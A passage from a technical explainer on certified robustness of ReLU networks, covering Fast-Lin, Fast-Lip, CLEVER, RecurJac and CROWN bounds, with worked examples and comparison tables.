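The recursion needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and it can also compute them. A neuron's value before activation is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, just like an output of a shorter network. Fast-Lin starts with the exact bounds of the first hidden layer. It then bounds each neuron of the second layer as the output of a network with one hidden layer, as in the calculation for p and q above. These bounds determine the second layer's slopes, which Fast-Lin uses to bound the third layer, and so on up to the margin.

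The bounds are sound by induction over the layers. The first layer's bounds are correct, so its lines enclose its ReLUs. This makes the second layer's bounds correct, and so on to the output. However, a loose bound in an early layer widens the band between the lines there, which loosens the bounds of every later layer and may make stable neurons appear unstable.

Suppose every layer has n neurons. To bound layer k, Fast-Lin carries an n-by-n matrix of coefficients back through k − 1 layers, and each step multiplies two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications. Layer k therefore takes about (k − 1)n³ multiplications, and the total for all m layers is proportional to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues derive this figure for CROWN, and the same count applies to Fast-Lin. Doubling the depth makes the computation about four times as long, and doubling the width makes it about eight times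 as long.

Fast-Lin can also reuse work between layers. For each new layer, it keeps the previous layer's coefficient matrices and multiplies each of them by the same new matrix, WₖDₖ₋₁. It still has to update all of them, because the constants depend on the sign of the total coefficient in every earlier layer. These updates account for the factor m². The forward method in the two-layer example needs only one such product per layer, but gives the weaker bound.

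For a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, computing the bounds takes about 2.7 billion multiplications for each ε. Classifying one image takes about 2.9 million, so one set of bounds requires as much computation as classifying roughly 900 images. Weng and colleagues compare the computation for a layer to forward propagation, which is accurate for a batch with one image per neuron in the layer. Matrix multiplication is also the operation that computers perform most efficiently. Bounding the same hidden layers with linear programming would require solving up to 4,096 linear programs.

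The final step takes much less computation than the hidden layers because the margin is a single output, so its coefficients form one row instead of a matrix. Each additional rival class adds only one more row. The bounds of the hidden neurons, which take most of the computation, are the same for all rivals at a given ε.

### Searching for the radius

All of this tests a single ε, and the certified radius is the largest ε that passes. If the slopes were fixed, the bound would fall in a straight line as ε grows and one division would give the answer. But a larger ball widens the range of every neuron, which changes l and u, hence the slopes, the coefficients and even the set of unstable neurons. The example network has only two neurons and already shows this:

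| ε | l | u | s | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum of that bound | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2x₂ + 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.833 | 1.667x₂ + 1.833 | 0.583 | 0.75 |
| 0.875 | −0.75 | 2.75 | 0.786 | 1.571x₂ + 1.661 | 0.286 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5x₂ + 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.125 | −1.25 | 3.25 | 0.722 | 1.444x₂ + 1.347 | −0.278 | 0 |

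Above ε = 0.5 the bound falls faster than the true margin and reaches zero at ε = 1, so Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 1.0. Interval arithmetic certifies 0.625, and the exact radius is 1.125.

In a real network there is no usable formula for the bound as a function of ε, so Fast-Lin uses a binary search. For each ε, it recomputes all the bounds, beginning with the first layer's l and u. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, it tries a larger ε, and otherwise a smaller one. It stops when it reaches the desired accuracy or a limit on attempts. In the example, a search might try 0.5 (pass), 1 (fail, since the bound is not positive), 0.75 (pass) and 0.875 (pass), and continue towards 1 from below.

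Fast-Lin's test can fail for one ball and pass for a larger one, whereas binary search normally requires that everything below some threshold passes and everything above it fails. When a neuron's range grows, the slope of its two lines may rise, which raises the lower line for positive z and lowers it for negative z. The new band may not contain the old one, so the bound can be higher for the larger ball.

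A network with one input shows the effect. Let

g = ReLU(x) − 0.3·ReLU(x + 10) + 3.05

and take the input x = −1. For the radii considered here the second neuron is always on, so the margin is ReLU(x) − 0.3x + 0.05, which is never below 0.05. No adversarial example exists. At ε = 1.5 the first neuron has l = −2.5 and u = 0.5, its slope is 1/6, and Fast-Lin's lower bound on the margin is about −0.017. The test fails. At ε = 2.4 the slope has risen to about 0.29, close to the 0.3 it has to offset, and the bound is about +0.038. The test passes. Over the whole range, the test passes up to ε = 1.25, fails from there to 2, passes again up to about 2.68 and then fails.

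None of this affects soundness. The ball of radius 1.5 lies inside the ball of radius 2.4, so a proof for the larger ball covers the smaller one, whatever the direct test at 1.5 returned. Every ε that passes is a valid certified radius, however the search reached it. But an irregular bound can lead the search to settle on a smaller radius than it could have certified. In this network, a search that begins at 1.5 moves down and settles near 1.25, which is less than half the radius of about 2.68 found by a search that begins at 2.4.

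### Kolter and Wong's earlier bound

Kolter and Wong (2017) computed the same bound before Fast-Lin, using a different derivation, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Their paper came out in November 2017, and Weng and colleagues released the Fast-Lin paper in April 2018.

Kolter and Wong began with the linear program over Ehlers's triangles. Every linear minimization problem has a dual, which is a maximization problem. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the original minimum, so a method that can construct one gets a valid certificate without solving either problem. Kolter and Wong showed that a backward pass through the network, much like the one that computes gradients in training, produces such solutions. At each unstable neuron, the pass multiplies coefficients of one sign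 by u/(u − l) and coefficients of the other sign by a free parameter α between 0 and 1. This α is the lower slope, the slope of a line through the origin that bounds the ReLU from below.

Kolter and Wong proposed tuning α by gradient descent when bounding the margin. This would have taken too long for every hidden neuron, so they fixed α = u/(u − l) for the pre-activation bounds. Positive and negative coefficients then get the same factor, and the pass becomes linear. The resulting diagonal matrix has entries 0, 1 and u/(u − l), like Fast-Lin's Dₖ, and they also computed l and u layer by layer. Their bound subtracts ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input coefficients, which matches Fast-Lin's formula for an ℓ∞ ball. It also subtracts the same |a||l| for each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient.

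Weng and colleagues write that the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for the layerwise bounds, and they refer readers to the other paper for a different justification of the slope. Zhang and colleagues also rate the two methods identically in a comparison table: both yield non-trivial bounds, handle several layers and scale to large networks, and neither supports activations other than ReLU.

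*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with Fast-Lin, helps explain this agreement by placing both methods in one framework. Replacing ReLUs by lines, layer by layer, is a quick way to bound the relaxed problem directly, while choosing a fixed α quickly bounds its dual. The paper proves that under mild conditions the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, so moving to the dual does not by itself change how tight the relaxation is.

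### Symbolic intervals and other concurrent work

Wang and colleagues introduced a similar symbolic method in the same month as Fast-Lin, in a verifier called ReluVal. Like Fast-Lin, it carries linear functions of the input through the network and uses the signs of the weights to combine lower and upper functions. It differs at unstable neurons, where the lower function can be negative and ReluVal replaces it with zero. If the upper function can also be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value. When a neuron's two functions coincide, as in the first layer, this encloses the ReLU between horizontal lines at heights 0 and u, so the neuron's bounds no longer depend on the input.

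On the example network at ε = 1, both neurons are unstable, so ReluVal's first bound on the margin is 0 − 3 + 2.25 = −0.75, the same as interval arithmetic's. ReluVal then improves its bounds by cutting the input region into smaller boxes. Splitting the range of x₁ in half is enough here. For x₁ between 0 and 1, neither neuron can exceed 2, and the margin is at least 0.25. For x₁ between 1 and 2, both neurons are on, and the bound is again 0.25. This is the exact minimum, whereas Fast-Lin's bound is 0.

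Splitting suits problems with few inputs. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal mainly on aircraft networks with five inputs, where it ran on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. ReluVal uses gradients to pick the most influential input for each split, which delays this growth but may not prevent it. Fast-Lin doesn't split at all, so its running time is predictable, but it can't tighten a bound that is too loose.

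*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (September 2018) presented Neurify, the successor to ReluVal. Neurify replaced the horizontal lines with what the paper calls symbolic linear relaxation, and it scaled to networks with more than 10,000 ReLUs. Salman and colleagues group Neurify with Fast-Lin and DeepZ, another 2018 method, because in all three the lower line has the same slope as the upper one. Several groups thus settled on parallel lines within about a year, and Kolter and Wong's paper has the earliest date.

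### What Fast-Lin added

Fast-Lin differs from Kolter and Wong's method mainly in its derivation and purpose. Kolter and Wong used the bound as a training objective to make networks robust, and obtained an MNIST classifier with a provable error below 8.4% against any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.1. Fast-Lin takes an existing network, even one not trained with verification in mind, and searches for the largest radius it can certify around each input. Its certified radii could therefore be compared with exact radii and with results from linear programming and attacks on the same networks.

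Weng and colleagues also gave explicit formulas for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ℓ1 and ℓ2. Kolter and Wong worked out only the ℓ∞ case in their first version, though they remarked that others were possible. Extending the bound to other norms changes only the norm in the last step.

The direct derivation requires no duality theory, only two lines per neuron and a rule for choosing between them, so it is easy to see the effect of using different lines or a different activation function. Zhang and colleagues built CROWN by changing these choices. The pre-activation bounds also identify which neurons can switch on or off within the ball, and Fast-Lip uses this information to bound the gradient of the margin.

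## Fast-Lip: bounding how fast the margin can change

Fast-Lip certifies a radius using the margin at the input and a bound on how fast the margin can fall near that input. If the margin is 2.25 and can fall by at most 3 per unit of input change, no change smaller than 0.75 brings it to zero. One run of the network gives the margin, so nearly all the computation goes into bounding the rate at which it can fall.

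### From a slope to a radius

The local Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which the margin can change per unit of input change within the ball of radius ε. Let L be any upper bound on it. Then no change smaller than

min(g(x₀)/L, ε)

can flip the prediction to the rival class.

To prove this, take such a change δ and move in a straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ. The line stays inside the ball, and the margin at its end is

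g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x₀ + tδ)·δ dt.

By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is at least −‖∇g‖q‖δ‖p, where q is the dual exponent of p. So if the gradient's ℓq norm is at most L throughout the ball, the margin at x₀ + δ is at least g(x₀) − L‖δ‖p, which is positive because ‖δ‖p is smaller than g(x₀)/L. The cap at ε is necessary because L bounds the gradient norm only inside the ball.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives essentially this proof for classifiers with continuous derivatives. It derives a usable L for neural networks with one hidden layer and a smooth substitute for the ReLU. The technique extends in principle to more layers, but the amount of computation grows quickly because it has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

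A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient does not exist. Weng and colleagues extended the guarantee to such networks a few months before Fast-Lip by using one-sided directional derivatives. The guarantee still holds because a straight line through the ball crosses finitely many linear pieces, the margin is continuous from one piece to the next, and on each piece the margin changes at a rate of at most L.

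### Why the constant should be local

The oldest way to get L is to multiply the induced norms of the weight matrices, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. A matrix's induced norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the product limits the slope everywhere, regardless of the ball. In the example network with two hidden neurons, the ℓ∞ norm of each weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, which is 2 for both layers. The product is 4, and the certified radius is 2.25/4 = 0.5625, half the exact radius of 1.125.

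A product of norms can be computed once and used for every input. But it assumes that the worst direction out of one layer is also the worst direction into the next, and the error from this assumption compounds with depth. Weng and colleagues found that, on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, the product of norms certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026 with one hidden layer and 0.00007 with two.

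Hein and Andriushchenko objected to any global constant for a more basic reason: an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. The global constant reflects only the sharp transitions, even for an input in the middle of a flat region. The local constants Hein and Andriushchenko computed were up to eight times smaller than those from the layer norms.

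### CLEVER: estimating the constant by sampling

The gradient at any single point is easy to compute, so one could sample many points in the ball and take the largest gradient norm. CLEVER, a robustness score proposed by Weng and colleagues, refines this by drawing 500 batches of 1,024 random points and keeping the largest gradient norm from each batch. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, limits which distributions these maxima can follow. CLEVER fits them with the reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, and uses that upper end as L.

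The method needs only gradients, so it works on large image classifiers that no certification method of the time could handle. The fitted curve passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for nearly all the images. The result is still an estimate, because a sampled maximum is never above the true one and extrapolating from the samples may still give too low a value for L. The radius may then be too large.

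A network with 784 inputs and one hidden neuron shows how badly this can go. Let

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + … + x₇₈₄ − 392)

and take the input x₀ = 0 with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. Raising every input to just over 0.501 makes the margin negative. But at a random point of the ball the inputs mostly cancel, and the chance that their sum exceeds 392 is below 10⁻⁴⁰. Half a million samples would almost certainly show a gradient of zero everywhere. That suggests L = 0 and a radius of 1, about twice the exact one.

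CLEVER makes milder errors of the same kind on real networks. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, an attack found an adversarial change smaller than the ℓ2 CLEVER score for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, so the score was not a lower bound for those images. On two other large networks, this happened for at most 4%. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later added a version based on second derivatives and a way to handle defences that hide the gradient, but the score remained an estimate.

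### The Fast-Lip bound

Fast-Lip computes a provably valid L instead of estimating it from samples. Within one linear piece of the network, each neuron stays either on or off, so the gradient depends only on this pattern and the weights. An upper bound on the gradient norm that holds for every pattern possible in the ball is therefore a valid L.

For a network with one hidden layer, let wᵢ be the weight of neuron i in the margin and Wᵢₖ the weight of input k in neuron i.

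1. **Sort the neurons.** Fast-Lin's pre-activation bounds l and u for the chosen ε show which neurons are always on, always off or unstable.
2. **Split each partial derivative.** The derivative of the margin with respect to input k is

   ∂g/∂xₖ = (sum of wᵢWᵢₖ over neurons that are on) + (sum of λᵢwᵢWᵢₖ over unstable neurons),

   where λᵢ is 1 if unstable neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. The first sum is fixed. Neurons that are always off contribute nothing.
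3. **Bound the second sum.** It is smallest when only the neurons with negative terms are on and largest when only those with positive terms are. Adding the fixed part gives a lower and an upper bound on the derivative.
4. **Combine the inputs.** For each input, take the larger of the two bounds in absolute value. The ℓq norm of the resulting vector is L, and the certified radius is min(g(x₀)/L, ε).

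In the example network both neurons are unstable for any ε above 0.5, so there is no fixed part, and

∂g/∂x₁ = λ₁ − λ₂,  ∂g/∂x₂ = λ₁ + λ₂.

The first partial derivative lies in [−1, 1] and the second in [0, 2], so their largest absolute values are 1 and 2. For an ℓ∞ ball, q is 1, so L = 1 + 2 = 3, and at ε = 1 the certified radius is 2.25/3 = 0.75. This is better than the 0.5625 from the layer norms and the 0.625 from interval arithmetic, but worse than Fast-Lin's 1.0.

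The certified radius depends on the choice of ε. At ε = 0.5 both neurons are still stable and L is only 2, but the cap limits the radius to 0.5. In the 784-input network, ε = 1 leaves the hidden neuron unstable, so L is 784 and the radius is about 0.0013, even though 784 is the exact local constant. At ε = 0.5 the bound u is zero, so the neuron is provably off and the margin cannot change. Fast-Lip then certifies 0.5, close to the exact radius of 0.501. A binary search over ε can find such values.

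### Where the bound loses tightness

Fast-Lip bounds each derivative separately, but a single on/off pattern determines all of them at once. The example has only four patterns:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Gradient of the margin | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 2) | 2 |
| on | off | (1, 1) | 2 |
| off | on | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| off | off | (0, 0) | 0 |

The true local Lipschitz constant is 2, which would certify the exact radius, 2.25/2 = 1.125. Fast-Lip gets 3 because it adds a partial derivative of size 1 in the first input, which requires exactly one neuron to be on, to a partial derivative of 2 in the second input, which requires both to be on.

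Checking every pattern would avoid this error, but a real network has far too many, and there is probably no general shortcut. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) cites a result by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that, even with one hidden layer, finding the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient is equivalent to Max-Cut, a standard NP-complete problem.

The error from the separate bounds depends on the norm. For an ℓ1 ball, q is ∞ and L is the largest single derivative, so combining the inputs adds no error. In the example, this gives 2, the exact value. This fits the experiments, in which Fast-Lip certified larger ℓ1 radii than Fast-Lin on networks with one hidden layer.

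For an ℓ2 ball, Fast-Lip's L in the example is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. Both weight matrices have an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the crude product of layer norms is 2, which is again exact. The product can also give a better bound than Fast-Lip in trained networks. On an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues report an average ℓ2 radius of 0.177 for the product and 0.065 for Fast-Lip, although they write that Fast-Lip outperforms the product. Since both bounds are sound, a user can compute both and keep the larger radius.

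Fast-Lip also treats every unstable neuron alike. Fast-Lin's lines have very little error for a barely unstable neuron, but Fast-Lip must assume that the neuron's whole contribution to the slope could vanish. In the example, L jumps from 2 to 3 as soon as ε passes 0.5, while Fast-Lin's bound on the margin changes gradually. This loosens Fast-Lip's bound most in deep networks, where neurons in the last few layers are likely to be unstable.

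### More than one hidden layer

For deeper networks Fast-Lip applies the same reasoning layer by layer. Suppose it already has an interval for the derivative of each neuron's pre-activation value with respect to input k. In the first layer these derivatives are simply weights, so the intervals are single numbers. The derivative of a neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum of these derivatives, in which

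- a neuron that is off contributes zero;
- a neuron that is on contributes its interval times its weight, with the ends swapped if the weight is negative;
- an unstable neuron contributes the same interval, stretched where necessary to include zero.

Adding up the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives the new interval. The last step of the recursion gives an interval for each derivative of the margin.

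The deeper example from the Fast-Lin section had a second hidden layer, p = y₁ − y₂ and q = y₁ + y₂, and the margin ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) + 2. At ε = 1 the q neuron is always on, and p and both first-layer neurons are unstable. The recursion gives these intervals:

| Derivative of | with respect to x₁ | with respect to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| p | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| q | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| margin | [−1, 3] | [−3, 1] |

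So L = 3 + 3 = 6. The margin at (1, 0) is 4, which gives a certified radius of 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Fast-Lin certifies a larger radius, ε = 1, for the same network.

Here even the bounds on the individual derivatives are loose. ∂g/∂x₁ cannot reach 3, because q would have to contribute 2, which requires both first-layer neurons to be on, and p would have to contribute 1, which requires the first neuron to be off. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic again, in the derivatives instead of the values. The true ranges are [0, 2] and [−2, 1], and the true local constant is 4.

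The recursion can also run from the margin back to the inputs. Weng and colleagues recommend this order because it is faster, as the method then carries a single row of intervals, like Fast-Lin's final step. The order also affects the result. In this example, the derivatives of the margin with respect to y₁ and y₂ lie in [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Continuing to the inputs gives [0, 3] and [−2, 1], so L is 5 and the radius is 0.8.

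### RecurJac: using known signs

RecurJac removes part of this looseness. In the deeper example, let μ be 1 if the p neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The derivative of the margin is 1 − μ with respect to y₁ and 1 + μ with respect to y₂. Neither can be negative, so ∂g/∂x₁ is largest when both first-layer neurons are on, whatever the state of p. Its value is then (1 − μ) + (1 + μ) = 2, because μ cancels. Fast-Lip maximized each term separately and got 3. Computing the other bounds in the same way gives L = 4, the exact constant, and raises the radius to 1.

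RecurJac finds neurons whose effect on the output has a known sign throughout the ball. For each derivative it bounds, it fixes those neurons in their worst-case state and merges their weights into the neighbouring layer. This leaves the same problem for a shallower network, so the procedure can repeat. Where the sign is unknown, it uses intervals instead. With one hidden layer there is nothing to merge, and for ReLUs RecurJac reduces to Fast-Lip. It also handles other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, by bounding their derivatives between l and u.

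Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh made a second improvement, to the certificate itself. The formula g(x₀)/L applies the worst slope in the whole ball to every step of the way out. But a point at distance t from the input lies in the smaller ball of radius t, where the slope limit L(t) may be lower. The margin therefore stays positive up to any radius R for which

∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt < g(x₀).

In the one-layer example, L(t) is 2 up to t = 0.5 and 3 beyond it. For R > 0.5 the integral is 1 + 3(R − 0.5), which reaches 2.25 at R ≈ 0.917, whereas the simple formula gives a radius of 0.75. In practice, the radius is divided into 30 steps and the value of L at the outer end of each step is used, which keeps the result sound.

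RecurJac's local Lipschitz constants were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's, but the gains in certified radius were more modest. On ordinarily trained MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and random target classes, the average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.024 to 0.029 with two hidden layers and from 0.019 to 0.024 with three. For a three-hidden-layer network trained on adversarial examples, it rose from 0.053 to 0.086. The recursion multiplies the running time by at most the number of layers. On a ten-layer network for CIFAR images, computing one constant took 10.5 seconds on one processor core.

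### Linear relaxation of the gradient

Fast-Lin avoided the looseness of interval arithmetic by propagating linear functions through the network. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did the same for the gradient. The chain rule multiplies the derivative J from the layers above by each neuron's state, which for an unstable neuron can be anything from 0 to 1 (the values in between cover the kink). The product therefore lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). As functions of J, these limits are shaped like a ReLU, so straight lines can enclose them just as they enclose an activation function. When the sign of J is unknown, RecurJac in effect uses horizontal lines, while Shi and colleagues use sloped ones and prove that no other pair of lines is tighter for a single neuron.

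When time allows, their method also splits unstable neurons into an on case and an off case. The one-layer example needs only one split. If the first neuron is on, the derivatives are 1 − λ₂ and 1 + λ₂. Neither can be negative, so the ℓ1 norm is their sum, which is 2. If the first neuron is off, the derivatives are −λ₂ and λ₂, and the norm is at most 2. Both cases give a bound of 2, which is the true constant and yields the exact radius of 1.125.

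Shi and colleagues compared the average constants for the first 100 test images on several networks, in the ℓ∞ norm and without splitting:

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, four layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR, six layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |

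Splitting for up to a minute per image reduced the 688 to 397 but hardly changed the 5,473. The last row improves on RecurJac twelvefold, but with a constant of a million, a margin of 10 gives a radius on the order of 0.00001.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. On a three-layer network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, a mixed-integer solver found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds, and the linear relaxation came within about 1% of it. With 64 neurons per layer, the solver had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best upper bound was three times the product of the layer norms.

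### Work since 2025

Later research has continued to develop both exact and approximate certified constants. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants for piecewise linear networks, including those with activation functions other than ReLU. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the constant in the ℓ2 norm, where the most accurate bounds come from semidefinite programming, which is more powerful than linear programming but needs more computation. That computation grows steeply with network depth, so the method splits the problem into smaller parts and uses information about the input region to tighten the bound. For smooth activation functions, *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) encloses all the derivatives in intervals over any box of inputs, much as Fast-Lip does for ReLUs. A survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still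 lists Fast-Lip among the certified local bounds and CLEVER as an estimate without a formal certificate.

Some applications need bounds on the gradient itself. For example, verifying a control barrier function, whose values indicate which states of a machine such as a robot are safe, requires bounds on both its values and its gradient. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses existing linear-bound methods to bound the values and extends those methods to bound the gradient.

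## CROWN: choosing the lower slope for each neuron

For an unstable ReLU, Fast-Lin gives the upper and lower lines the same slope, u/(u − l). CROWN keeps the upper line but chooses the lower line's slope separately for each neuron. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this raised the average certified radius on large networks by 19% to 26%. CROWN can also certify a smaller radius than Fast-Lin, as it does on the two-neuron example.

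### Which lower lines are valid

A lower line is valid if it stays at or below the ReLU for every z between l and u. Any line αz with a slope α from 0 to 1 is valid, whatever l and u are, for the same reason as Fast-Lin's lower line: αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. A slope above 1 would put the line above the ReLU for positive z, and a slope below 0 would do so for negative z.

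Some lines that pass below the origin are also valid, but none is worth using, because between l and u each lies on or below some line αz with α from 0 to 1.

CROWN and Fast-Lin use the same upper line, which passes through (l, 0) and (u, u). An upper line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. This is the lowest line that meets both conditions, so there is no slope to choose.

### The adaptive rule

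Zhang and colleagues choose the lower slope by comparing the two ends of the neuron's range:

α = 1 if u ≥ |l|, and α = 0 otherwise.

The reason is the area between the two lines. At z = l the upper line has height 0 and the lower line has height αl, so the gap is α|l|. At z = u the heights are u and αu, and the gap is (1 − α)u. The lines enclose a trapezoid of width u + |l|, with area

(u + |l|)(α|l| + (1 − α)u)/2.

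This expression is linear in α, so its minimum lies at one end of the interval from 0 to 1. The area is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and at α = 0 if u is smaller. If the two are equal, every slope gives the same area. The minimum area is (u + |l|)/2 times the smaller of u and |l|.

With Fast-Lin's slope, both gaps equal u|l|/(u + |l|), and the area is u|l|. CROWN's area is never larger than this, and it is much smaller when the range lies mostly on one side of zero:

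| l | u | CROWN's α | Triangle | CROWN | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

In the last row the area is almost as small as the triangle's, though CROWN uses only one lower line. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) states the rule as a theorem about the pair of lines that encloses the smallest area. DeepPoly, a 2019 verifier, works the same way, and LeCates and Wu treat it and CROWN as equivalent in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026).

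In the first hidden layer, a neuron's range is centred on its value at the input x₀ because the perturbation ball is symmetric, so u is at least |l| exactly when that value is zero or positive. CROWN therefore gives the neuron the lower line z if it is on at x₀ and the lower line 0 if it is off, which extends its behaviour at x₀ to the whole ball. In deeper layers, the ranges are usually not centred on the values at x₀, so CROWN can choose 0 for a neuron that is on at x₀, or z for one that is off.

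### Two sets of coefficients

The backward pass works as in Fast-Lin, except that the sign of a coefficient now determines the slope as well as the constant. Suppose that the pass has reached layer k and that the output of neuron i has the coefficient vᵢ in the lower bound. For an unstable neuron with upper slope sᵢ = uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ), there are two cases:

- if vᵢ ≥ 0, the neuron gets its lower line, so the new coefficient is aᵢ = vᵢαᵢ and there is no constant;
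- if vᵢ < 0, the neuron gets its upper line, so the new coefficient is aᵢ = vᵢsᵢ and the bound falls by |aᵢ||lᵢ|.

The rest of the pass is the same as in Fast-Lin. An upper bound needs a second row of coefficients with the two cases swapped. Positive coefficients get the factor sᵢ and raise the bound by |aᵢ||lᵢ|, and negative coefficients get the factor αᵢ.

For all outputs at once, Zhang and colleagues write this as two recursions:

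Ωₖ₋₁ = (ΩₖWₖ) ∘ ωₖ₋₁ for the lower bounds,
Λₖ₋₁ = (ΛₖWₖ) ∘ λₖ₋₁ for the upper bounds.

Λ and Ω both start as the identity matrix at the output. The symbol ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The matrices ω and λ hold the slopes, and a neuron's slope can differ between outputs. At the input layer, all entries of ω and λ are 1. If every αᵢ equals sᵢ, then Ω and Λ are equal at every layer, and the method reduces to Fast-Lin.

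The difference p = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) from the example network, with input (1, 0) and ε = 1, shows the two rows. Both neurons have l = −1 and u = 3, so α = 1 and s = 0.75. The bounds are

0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.75 ≤ p ≤ −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.75,

and the coefficients of x₁ have opposite signs. Fast-Lin's two bounds both had the linear part 1.5x₂.

CROWN needs both bounds for every hidden neuron, so it carries two coefficient matrices back through the network, while Fast-Lin carries one. This about doubles the number of multiplications. Fast-Lin also reuses the product WₖDₖ₋₁ for the next layer, which CROWN can't do because its slopes differ from row to row. In tests on large networks, CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

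### A case where the rule helps

The next example has the same hidden layer, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, but the input is now (−1, 0) and the output is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). At ε = 1, both neurons have l = −3 and u = 1. The output is never negative and is 0 at the input itself, so its exact minimum is 0.

Fast-Lin uses the slope 1/4 for both lower lines:

0.25z₁ + 0.25z₂ = 0.5x₁.

Since x₁ can be as low as −2, Fast-Lin's lower bound is −1. CROWN sets both lower lines to 0 because u is smaller than |l|, so its lower bound is 0, which is exact.

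The difference changes the certified radius. If we add 0.5 to the output and treat the result as a margin, the margin is positive for every input. CROWN proves this for a ball of any size, because both neurons are off at the centre and their lower lines stay at 0. Fast-Lin's lower bound reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.707, which is therefore its certified radius.

### A case where the rule hurts

Now return to the original example, with the margin g = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.25 and the input (1, 0). At ε = 1 CROWN gives the first neuron the lower line z₁, while the second neuron keeps its upper line:

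g ≥ z₁ − 0.75(z₂ + 1) + 2.25 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 1.5.

The minimum over the ball is −0.25, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. Fast-Lin's lower bound was 0 and the true minimum is 0.25, so CROWN's bound is looser here, even though the area at each neuron has fallen from 3 to 2.

With equal slopes, x₁ cancels between the two neurons, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it. CROWN multiplies z₁ by 1 and z₂ by 0.75, which leaves 0.25x₁ in the bound and increases the coefficient of x₂ from 1.5 to 1.75. For ε ≥ 0.5, CROWN's bound is 2.75 − 3ε, which reaches zero at ε = 11/12. CROWN therefore certifies a radius of about 0.917, compared with 1.0 for Fast-Lin and an exact radius of 1.125.

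The area criterion doesn't account for this because it treats each neuron separately. The area divided by the width of the range is the average gap between the lines, with all values of z counted equally, but the final bound depends on the gap at a single input, the worst one in the ball. For CROWN this input is (0, −1), where z₁ = −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. Fast-Lin's lower line is at −0.75 there and CROWN's is at −1, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.25 between the two bounds. A smaller area at every neuron therefore doesn't guarantee a tighter bound on the margin.

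Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fastened CROWN* that replacing a neuron's line with a tighter one can never loosen the network's final bound, provided each neuron uses the same pair of lines in every bound that involves it. One lower line is tighter than another if it is higher at every point strictly between l and u. Two lines αz with different slopes cross at the origin, so neither is tighter than the other. The theorem therefore cannot be used to rank the slopes from 0 to 1, and the area rule is only a plausible way to choose among them.

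A user can run both methods and keep the larger radius, or search for better slopes directly.

### Tuning the slopes: α-CROWN

Lyu and colleagues extended Kolter and Wong's idea of tuning α into a full method, called FROWN, which also tunes the lines used to bound the hidden neurons. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, ran a similar search efficiently on graphics processors. Their version became known as α-CROWN. It looks for

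max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)),

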